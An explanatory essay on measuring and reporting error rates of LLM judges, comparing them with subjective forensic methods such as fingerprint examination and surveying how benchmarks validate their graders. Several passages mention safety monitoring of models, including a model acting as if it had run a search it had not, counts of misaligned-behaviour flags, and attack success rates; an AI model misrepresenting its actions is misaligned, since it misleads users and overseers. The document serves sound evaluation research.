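# Reporting validated error rates for LLM-graded and other subjective evaluations

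## What an error rate is and why graded evaluations have one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Suppose researchers report that a model answered 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly. If the questions are multiple choice, code can mark the answers against a key with little risk of error. But many benchmarks include tasks that can't be marked this way, such as writing a legal argument or giving feedback on a student's program. Someone has to decide whether each answer is good enough, and because human graders are slow and expensive, researchers often use a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge. The 60% is then the share of answers that the judge passed. How close that is to the share of correct answers depends on how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails correct ones.

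The problem is older than language models. Fingerprint and firearms examiners can also be wrong when they tell courts that two samples come from the same source. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to the US president from a council of scientists and engineers, divides such methods into objective and subjective ones. An objective method consists of steps defined in enough measurable detail that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, can carry them out. A subjective method leaves key steps to judgement, such as which features of a fingerprint to compare and how similar they must be. For example, to establish drunkenness, courts once relied on police officers' descriptions of a person's behaviour and the smell of alcohol. Chemical tests later replaced these impressions with a measurement.

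An LLM judge is software, but it belongs with the fingerprint examiner rather than the chemical test. Its instructions may require answers to be "accurate and complete", but no fixed rule determines which omissions matter or how much, so the verdict depends on how the model weighs them. PCAST likened the fingerprint examiner's procedure to a black box inside the head. Nobody can check such a procedure step by step, so testers give the examiner or model cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

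### Verdict against truth

Counting mistakes takes two facts about each item: the grader's verdict and the truth. In practice "the truth" is a reference label, a verdict that the testers treat as true because they built the item that way or because experts supplied it. Take 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct, and a judge that makes both kinds of mistake:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
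|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Judge fails it | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the grader calls positive. Here "positive" means correct, so the judge's sensitivity is 450 out of 500, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the grader calls negative, here 350 out of 500, or 0.7. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.3. The base rate is the true share of positive items, here 50%.

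The judge passes 600 answers, so the team reports 60% when the truth is 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with exactly these two rates. The general rule is

raw score = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

and it is worth trying a few values. A model that gets everything wrong still scores 30% with this judge. A model that gets everything right scores 90%. At a true accuracy of 75% the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel; below that point the judge flatters the model, and above it the judge does the model an injustice. The same arithmetic holds when a judge picks the better of two answers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, with the win rate in place of the accuracy.

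As the true pass rate goes from 0 to 100%, the rate this judge reports goes only from 30 to 90%, a range 0.6 times as wide. That 0.6 is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and its scores carry no information. J is the fraction of a true difference that appears in the scores, so with a J of 0.6, a true improvement of ten points appears as six. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can also reverse the calculation and recover the true 50%.

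A single overall error rate is not enough for this purpose, because real judges tend to err much more in one direction than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. It was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts overall, but it credited 10.4% of the absent points and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly every mistake raised the score.

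*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a far worse imbalance. Fourteen models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still be correct about 91% of the time. A judge that passed everything would do slightly better, at 92.5%. If its rates held, the first judge would give a score of 85.5% to a model whose feedback was valid only half the time.

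The meaning of a false positive or false negative also depends on which outcome counts as positive. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, treats a violation as positive. Three of the judges, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrong flags was about fourteen to one with one prompt, twenty to one with another, and five to one once the prompt included worked examples. Leniency towards bad answers therefore appears as false negatives in *UDHRBench* and as false positives in the work of Jain and colleagues. Because the balance between the two errors changed with the prompt, an error rate applies to a model and its prompt together.

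### Rare events

Safety evaluations often measure rare behaviours, and for these even a good grader can produce a very inaccurate rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and that a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 transcripts with misbehaviour, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false positives. The grader therefore flags 590 transcripts in total, and the raw score is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%.

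This grader is 95% accurate because 9,500 of its 10,000 verdicts are right. But someone who hears "95% accurate" will probably think a flag is 95% likely to be right. The probability that a flag is right is called the positive predictive value, and here it is 16%. It depends on the base rate as much as on the grader. A grader that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on these transcripts.

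PCAST describes positive predictive value as the quantity of most interest in a criminal trial, and it also depends on the base rate there. At the same error rates, a match found by searching 100,000 samples is less likely to be correct than a match with one person whom other evidence already implicates.

Rates this low occur in practice. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. They note that if that share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models check citations and found that if 2% of citations are bad, roughly 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms, so a flag raises the chance that a citation is bad only from 2%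 to about 4%.

False positives also obscure differences between models. If a new model misbehaves in 50 of 10,000 transcripts where the old one did so in 100, the 95% grader flags 545 transcripts instead of 590, a drop of less than 8% even though the misbehaviour has halved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. A steady rate of false positives would have hidden most of such an improvement, so the size of the drop is some evidence that the improvement is real. The drop could also reflect a difference in the false positive rate between the two models, and the overview doesn't give the error rates needed to tell.

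A low count of a behaviour means that the grader's false positive rate is also low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade ChatGPT conversations and counted misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, with measurement procedures they describe as validated but possibly imperfect. For GPT-5.4, they counted 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That count includes any false alarms, so the false positive rate on that traffic can hardly be much above 35 in 100,000. The count does not limit how many cases the grader could have missed.

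Missed cases are also harder to test for, because a tester needs real examples to see how many the grader catches. At a base rate of 1%, a random batch of 50 conversations contains half an example on average. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI use may disempower people, compares its main classifiers with human labels on 50 conversations selected to cover different levels of severity. It reports only a more limited check of its classifiers for actual harm, because there were so few cases.

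### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Evaluators who publish something about their grader often publish a figure for consistency or agreement, and readers may take it for accuracy. Consistency means that a grader gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. Agreement means that two graders give the same verdict. Accuracy means that the verdict is true. PCAST uses the words repeatable, reproducible and accurate for roughly these properties, and asks for all of them. (The word "reliability" is a trap here. Statisticians often use it for consistency alone, while PCAST uses it for all of these properties together.)

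A judge that always prefers whichever of two answers comes first is consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two with a milder form of this fault. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with coefficients of at least 0.95. But when the researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders, these judges favoured one position about 69% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. An unbiased judge would favour each position 50% of the time.

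A judge can also be consistent because it misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited answers in ways that should leave the verdict alone and in ways that should change it. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping the same verdict after harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to edits that should have changed it.

Some evaluators use KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistent the items on a checklist are with one another, but it cannot replace an error rate. Zhu computed it on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and on reference labels that contained no errors, and got 0.5223 and 0.5231 respectively. Zhu concedes that the two values were so close partly by coincidence, but a simulation provides stronger evidence: with the judge's error rate fixed, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient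 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Agreement between raters is closer to accuracy, though how close depends on which raters are compared. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people scored model-written analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, on a coefficient whose maximum is 1. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The judges apparently share a scoring tendency that the human annotators lack. These weak correlations are limited evidence of the judges' accuracy, however, because the people agreed so little that even an excellent judge would correlate poorly with their average.

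When the second grader is a trusted expert, agreement is the closest available measure of accuracy, but the percentage can still mislead because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Norman and colleagues found that a judge that agreed with the human labels 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement probably does not explain all of that gap. With two equally common options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the 85% figure excludes pairs that people scored as ties.

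### Grader error and sampling error

Careful evaluators already put error bars on their scores, but ordinary error bars cover only sampling error, the variation due to which questions ended up in the test. They don't cover the grader's mistakes. For a score of 60% on 1,000 questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 57% to 63%. In the example above, the true score was 50%, well outside that interval. With 100,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 59.7% to 60.3%, making the wrong score look more certain.

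Lee and colleagues simulated this with the same judge and a test of 1,000 items, repeating the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true accuracy. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of the runs. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues observe that standard methods for such intervals assume that the grader's labels are true. Measuring how far that assumption fails requires a comparison with reference labels.

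PCAST held, in an addendum to its report, that the only way to establish the validity of a subjective forensic method is to test how often examiners get the right answer. People still disagree about whether those who rely on AI evaluations, or on some forensic methods, must measure and report how often the graders are wrong. It is also unclear how much weight the verdicts deserve if they don't.

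## What AI evaluators now report about their graders

Grading by language model became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They collected six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, then gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong LLM judges match human preferences about as well as people match one another. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the later spread of LLM judges largely to results of this kind.

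The 85% leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts, which made up more than a third of the votes on the first turn of the conversations. With ties included, and GPT-4 counted as undecided whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict, agreement fell to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% by chance. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. Developers now mostly want to compare models of similar quality, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

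The same paper also tests how often the judge is wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it solve the problem first and then showed it its own solution, the number fell to 3 of 20. These are false positive rates measured against known answers, though on a tiny sample. The abstract gives the agreement figure but not these rates.

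### What recent benchmarks publish

Many benchmark designers now test their judge and publish the result. Six examples from 2025 and 2026 cover different kinds of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on professional tasks. *Idea2Plan* (2025) scored research plans, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) scored answers to questions about statutes, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared reports by automated research systems. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) measured how often attacks get models to produce harmful answers.

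| Source | Who supplied the reference labels | Size of the test | Result for the judge | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Human graders | Replications of 5 papers | F1 of 0.83 | Human grading treated as ideal |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in each occupation | 208 tasks | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% |
| *Idea2Plan* | Two annotators, with a third for disputes | 30 plans | F1 of 0.937 for the best judge | 88.4% |
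| *Beyond Case Law* | Two of the authors | GPT-4o's answers | 88.3% agreement | Kappa of 0.88 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Five experts per pair | 10 pairs | 68% agreement | Below 68% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Two safety experts | 270 responses | 86.7% agreement | Kappa of 0.692 |

The figures for the judges look similar but measure different things. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that are right, with sensitivity. It doesn't show whether the judge is more often too lenient or too strict, so a reader who knows only the F1 can't tell which way to adjust the score. The judge in the worked example above, which reports 60% when the truth is 50%, has an F1 of 0.82. A judge that passed 400 of the 500 correct answers and 78 of the 500 wrong ones would have the same F1 but would report 48%. *Idea2Plan* also gives the direction of the error, reporting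 that every judge tested produced more false positives than false negatives.

PaperBench's judge had an overall F1 of 0.83, but its F1 also varied by kind of requirement. The judge checks whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match the paper. Its F1 was 0.94 on matching results but only 0.72 on code. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall. By the judge's count, it met 35.4% of the code requirements, 1.8% of the requirements about running the code and 0.7% of those about results. Nearly all of its credit therefore came from the code requirements, which the judge grades worst. Starace and colleagues published the judge's scores uncorrected, with error bars for the variation between runs, and noted that the judge is less accurate than an expert.

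The weakest agents' scores are somewhat reassuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini each scored only about 5% on code, so the judge probably didn't wrongly pass much more than 5% of the code requirements in their submissions. These scores don't show how often it wrongly passes a stronger agent's more plausible code.

Patwardhan and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, were more cautious with their automated grader. They based their headline results on professionals, who spent over an hour on each comparison, and offered the automated grader only as an experimental substitute. Their agreement statistic gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. This makes both the automated grader's 65.7% agreement and the people's 70.8% less impressive than they sound.

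The GPT-5-based grader agreed less with the experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Lower agreement can't confirm that explanation, because it doesn't show which side the grader favoured. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, as it had been on MT-Bench when the chatbots were far apart in quality.

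Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, report results from two large medical benchmarks that compared their LLM judges with panels of clinicians. HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, found macro-F1 scores of 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. MedHELM, with 49 clinicians, found an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between its panel of LLM judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. Perfect agreement would be 1 on either measure. The judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high. Li and colleagues attribute this limit to legitimate disagreement among experts.

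### Benchmarks that give both kinds of error

*Beyond Case Law* reports the full two-by-two table for its judge, so readers can calculate the judge's error rates. The human raters marked 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers as correct, and the judge marked 62.1% as correct. The judge passed 85% of the correct answers (sensitivity, 61.2/72.0) and failed 97% of the wrong ones (specificity, 27.1/28.0). It is too strict, and its raw score is almost ten points too low. The 88.3% agreement rate alone would not show the direction or size of this error. *Beyond Case Law* attributes the strictness to the judge's tendency to fail answers that are true but underspecified.

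*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, where "positive" means unsafe. Since the judge appears to miss more violations than it wrongly flags, the authors describe their attack success rates as conservative lower bounds. The judge disagreed with the experts on 36 of 270 responses, missing 26 violations (9.6% of 270) and wrongly flagging 10 safe responses (3.7% of 270). Both rates are therefore shares of all the responses, whereas the usual definitions divide false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of unsafe ones.

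The usual false positive rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of safe responses alone. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels were correct, which implies roughly 196 unsafe responses and 74 safe ones. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. At these rates, the raw score is too low only when more than about half of the attacks succeed. If 20% succeeded, the judge would report about 28%. The claim that the raw score is a lower bound holds for the audited sample as a whole, but it would fail for any model or type of attack with a low success rate.

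Some benchmarks choose a statistic that makes such mistakes harder. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges on 2,458 human-labelled checks and scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that passes everything therefore gets 50%, however many of the items deserve to pass. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives Youden's J. *ProfBench* (2025), whose questions require professional knowledge, takes the share of criteria that the judge marked as met for each model under test and subtracts the share that humans marked as met. It then lowers the judge's rating if the judge over-rewards or over-penalises particular models. Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy would show this fault, which is the one most likely to put models in the wrong order.

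### Graders that decide safety results

*SciIntBench* (2026), a safety evaluation that tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges and checked both against human labels. Three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 matched the annotators' majority label on 90.8% of the responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both between the judges and the annotators and among the annotators.

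The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the responses in the full evaluation. If they departed from the human majority independently, they would agree only about 84% of the time, so they must depart from it mostly on the same responses. The judges could be right and the annotators wrong on some of these, but a second judge clearly adds much less of a check than an independent one would. Li and colleagues make the general point that agreement can't distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance.

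Judges can also disagree widely about safety. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching scenarios. On crisis handling, Claude marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures and Gemini 9.7%. On keeping appropriate boundaries, GPT-5 marked 28.6% as failures and Gemini 5.4%. A developer could cut its published failure rate by two thirds or more by choosing a different judge.

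Keeman and Keeman compared all three judges with a psychologist's ratings of 173 messages to find out which judge was closest to the truth. Gemini rated crisis handling nearly two points higher than the psychologist did on a scale from 0 to 5. The psychologist worked for their lab and had helped design the rating scale. Keeman and Keeman say, with unusual clarity, that one person's ratings show a direction and are not validated agreement.

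Frontier developers' safety documents can give readers less information than this. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT‑6 Astra doesn't include its grader's error rates.

### How evaluators collect the reference labels

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels behind it, and evaluators collect these in ways that can make a judge look better than it is. For example, in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, the judge correlated better with the human annotators than they did with one another. According to the paper, this is probably because the judge was compared with the average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual errors, while the people were compared with one another in pairs.

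Suppose, for example, that the judge and every expert are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two experts then agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of three experts 74% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one expert. The judge seems six points better than an expert, although they are equally accurate. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem on MT-Bench by comparing individuals with individuals.

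Another problem arises when experts see the judge's verdict before they give their own. For *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark on financial research, experts reviewed a random 20% of the judge's results for each model. The sample was large and well chosen, and one expert found 495 of the 6,840 outputs invalid, or 7.2%. But the experts could see the judge's scores and explanations, and they marked an output as valid if it was "broadly consistent" with the rubric and their own view. Someone grading from scratch might well have disagreed more often, so 7.2% is probably a minimum.

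Small samples are also common. *The Alien Space of Science* reports 68% agreement, based on 50 human judgements on ten pairs of reports, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. The judge could therefore be only slightly better than a coin toss or as good as GPT-4 seemed on MT-Bench.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with verdicts that a program can't read. In *SciIntBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to return a valid verdict for about 4.5% of the responses, and the agreement figures exclude these cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts an unreadable verdict as a failed criterion when scoring models and as an error when testing the judge. This approach is stricter, and it measures the judge as it is used in the benchmark. *ClinConsensus* also regraded 11 models with GPT-5.1 in place of its own physician-aligned judge. GPT-5.1 passed fewer criteria for every model,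 and some models changed places in the ranking.

Many LLM judges make several small decisions that a program combines into one label. That label can be wrong even when most of the decisions are right, so *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checks the final labels from which it computes its main results. The raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two frontier models. The paper reports agreement with the people and with the models separately, which matters because a model that agrees with an LLM judge may share its mistakes.

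Some evaluators also publish a figure for their graders' consistency. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system that writes grading criteria automatically, tested four judges against expert labels on more than 3,400 items from *ProfBench*. It also reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria across eight runs, which is not a measure of accuracy.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) uses agreement among judges to decide which grading criteria to keep. It compared three experts with a panel of three models on 4,052 items. The models disagreed on 616 items, and the experts also disagreed on 371 of those. Disagreement among the models is therefore a useful warning that an item is hard to grade. But the experts were unanimous on the other 245, so a benchmark that drops every criterion the models dispute will lose some that experts agree on.

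### How many studies check their judge at all

The benchmarks above are unusual in having a published check on their graders. In health care, Li and colleagues screened 11,727 records and found 49 studies that used an LLM judge. Thirteen of these involved no human experts in validating it, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any form of bias, and just three tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict. None tested whether the judge's behaviour stayed the same over time, although providers regularly change or withdraw their models. Even the studies that involved experts may not have reported how often the judge passed bad answers or failed good ones.

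In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four conferences and analysed the 3,334 on common text-generation tasks. The share using an LLM judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared an LLM judge with human evaluation. If the 46% and 16% are both shares of all that year's papers, about a third of the papers that used an LLM judge compared it with human evaluation.

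Yang and colleagues used models to read the papers, so their own counts contain grader errors, which they report. In a hand-checked sample, the models found every paper that used an LLM judge, but 16% of the papers they identified did not use one, so the 46% figure may be somewhat too high. The model that checked whether a paper had validated its judge agreed with human annotators 88.9% of the time. The true share of judge-using papers with a check could differ from a third by a fair amount, but it is unlikely to be close to all of them.

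### What reporting guidance asks for

Two recent proposals, one more specific than the other, would make these checks routine. The LLJ Cards from Chehbouni and colleagues contain 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. They cover the whole evaluation, including who it is for, what the criteria leave out, which prompts the evaluators tried and what harm a wrong result could do. Two are about whether the evaluators have tested the judge for validity and reliability, and another is about which metrics and baselines they used. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that evaluators usually check only the correlation with a reference metric, which covers just one aspect of validity. But none of the 45 questions explicitly requires sensitivity or specificity, so an evaluator could answer them all and still report the judge's accuracy only as an agreement percentage.

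James Fiedler, a researcher at the jobs company Indeed, asks for exactly these numbers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler describes publishing raw judge scores without correction or confidence intervals as common practice, and sets out seven things that a report should do instead:

1. State what quantity the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If it is corrected, name the method.
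2. Distinguish between measuring one model and comparing two, which is harder.
3. Describe the calibration set, the items with both a judge's verdict and a reference label. Give its size and say whether it is shared between models or specific to each.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of random variation they include.
5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with confidence intervals.
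6. When comparing models, give the difference between the judge's J on one model and its J on the other, with a confidence interval.
7. Make a weaker claim if J is low or differs much between the models.

Fiedler puts most weight on the last three, after an experiment in which correcting the scores with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead. *Beyond Case Law* nearly meets the fifth item. Its table yields all three numbers, but only for GPT-4o's answers, so a reader can't tell whether the judge is equally strict with other models. *ProfBench* comes closest to meeting the sixth, because it measures the judge's bias separately for each model.

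Fiedler's list doesn't include who supplied the reference labels or how often those people disagreed, even though his sensitivity and specificity are both calculated as if the labels were correct. *Idea2Plan* and *GDPval* publish that information. A report that followed both their example and Fiedler's list would let readers judge the labels as well as the grader.

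## The case for requiring a measured error rate

Evaluators who follow Fiedler's list publish their judge's sensitivity and specificity. Critics of forensic science go further and argue that a subjective verdict, however experienced the person giving it, should carry no weight until someone has measured how often such verdicts are wrong.

### What the 2009 report found

Courts had no independent way to check a fingerprint or hair comparison until DNA analysis provided one in the 1990s. By 2016, DNA analysis had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, and PCAST notes that many of those convictions relied in part on faulty forensic testimony. In one FBI study, scientists used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which the bureau's examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In nine cases (11%), the hairs came from different people.

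In 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. FBI scientists later wrote that the examiner had first marked seven points on the crime-scene print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better.

The US National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reviewed the whole field. Its chapter on particular methods, *Descriptions of Some Forensic Science Disciplines*, separates methods built on theory and research, such as DNA analysis and toxicology, from methods that practitioners developed through observation and experience. Nobody had designed experiments to test the reliability of many methods in the second group. DNA analysis did well partly because researchers had at least approximately estimated its false positive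 rate.

Fingerprint examiners mostly follow a procedure called ACE-V. The examiner *analyses* the print from the crime scene (the latent print), *compares* it with a known print and *evaluates* whether the two are similar enough. A second examiner may then *verify* the result. The committee found that this procedure does not guard against bias and gives too little assurance that two examiners will reach the same conclusion, according to *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018). Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. The committee concluded that there were too few studies to know how reliable or reproducible this method was.

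### PCAST's argument

Seven years later, PCAST turned this complaint into a requirement, based on the difference between objective and subjective methods. A laboratory using an objective method, such as DNA analysis, can test each step separately because each step is precisely defined. Fingerprint comparison is subjective because the examiner decides which features to mark, how much each one matters and how much similarity is enough. Examiners differ on whether to require a fixed number of shared features, such as eight or twelve, and on whether enough similarities can outweigh an unexplained difference. Since nobody can inspect these choices directly, PCAST wants testers to count examiners' mistakes on pairs of known origin.

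Ordinary casework can't supply this count. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of only one mistake among 11 million identifications. PCAST points out that this assumes every mistake had been discovered. It dismisses the argument from experience for the same reason, since examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases and so can't know how often they are wrong or learn from their mistakes.

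The last step concerns what a match is worth as evidence. PCAST quotes a federal judge in an early DNA case, who compared the matching patterns to pictures. Without a probability, the jury can't tell whether the shared feature is as ordinary as a face having two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa. The weight of a match can be written as a ratio, which statisticians call the Bayes factor:

weight of a match = sensitivity ÷ false positive rate

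The weight of a declared match is how many times more likely an examiner is to declare a match when the samples share a source than when they don't. With a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a weight of 900, and a rate of 1 in 10 gives a weight of 9. Without a measured false positive rate, nobody can tell which of these is closer to the true weight.

PCAST concludes that an untested match has "no probative value". This goes further than the argument supports, because someone with reason to think that examiners do better than chance should give a match some weight, even if they don't know how much. PCAST's more practical point is that jurors who aren't given an error rate will guess one, and their guesses are far too low. In one online experiment, mock jurors put the false positive rate for fingerprints at 1 in 5.5 million.

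PCAST therefore requires black-box studies before a subjective method can count as foundationally valid. The test samples must resemble those in real cases, and nobody in contact with the examiners may know the answers. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance, make their data available and have no stake in the result. Separate groups must also reach similar conclusions.

### How the FBI tested fingerprint examiners

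After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee recommended a test of examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran the test and reported it in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They recruited 169 practising examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. The team made 744 pairs from 356 latent prints and 484 known prints. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224.

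Two random fingerprints often look nothing alike, so to keep the second group from being too easy, the team searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent ones. Each examiner had several weeks to judge about 100 pairs in a fixed order, without going back. They could reject a latent print as unusable, identify the two prints as coming from the same source, exclude that possibility, or call the comparison inconclusive.

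In 4,083 comparisons of different-finger pairs, examiners considered the latent print good enough for an identification. Six of these comparisons ended in a false identification, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Examiners made the opposite mistake much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the same-finger pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% said they knew of no wrongful exclusion they had made since their training, which supports PCAST's doubts about learning from casework.

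No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who didn't know the first verdict would probably have caught all six. The US Department of Justice suggested to PCAST that two examiners' error rates could be multiplied to estimate how often both would err. PCAST rejected this because some pairs are harder than others and may mislead both examiners. The FBI study's results for exclusions support PCAST's objection. Multiplying the 7.5% false exclusion rate by itself gives about 0.56%, but Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a same-finger pair 0.85% of the time.

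A subjective method should also give the same answer twice. In a follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners on some of the same pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive.

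### From counts to upper bounds

PCAST recalculated the FBI study's 0.1% error rate after excluding 455 inconclusive results, because the evidence used against a defendant normally comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. That left six errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604.

PCAST then asked how high the true rate could be, given that the study found only six errors. If the true rate were 1 in 306, 3,628 comparisons would produce about 12 errors on average, and the chance of seeing six or fewer would be only 5%. A higher rate would make so few errors even less likely, so the upper 95% confidence bound is 1 in 306. PCAST wanted jurors to hear this figure because underestimating the false positive rate could help convict an innocent person.

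The bound matters most when a study finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

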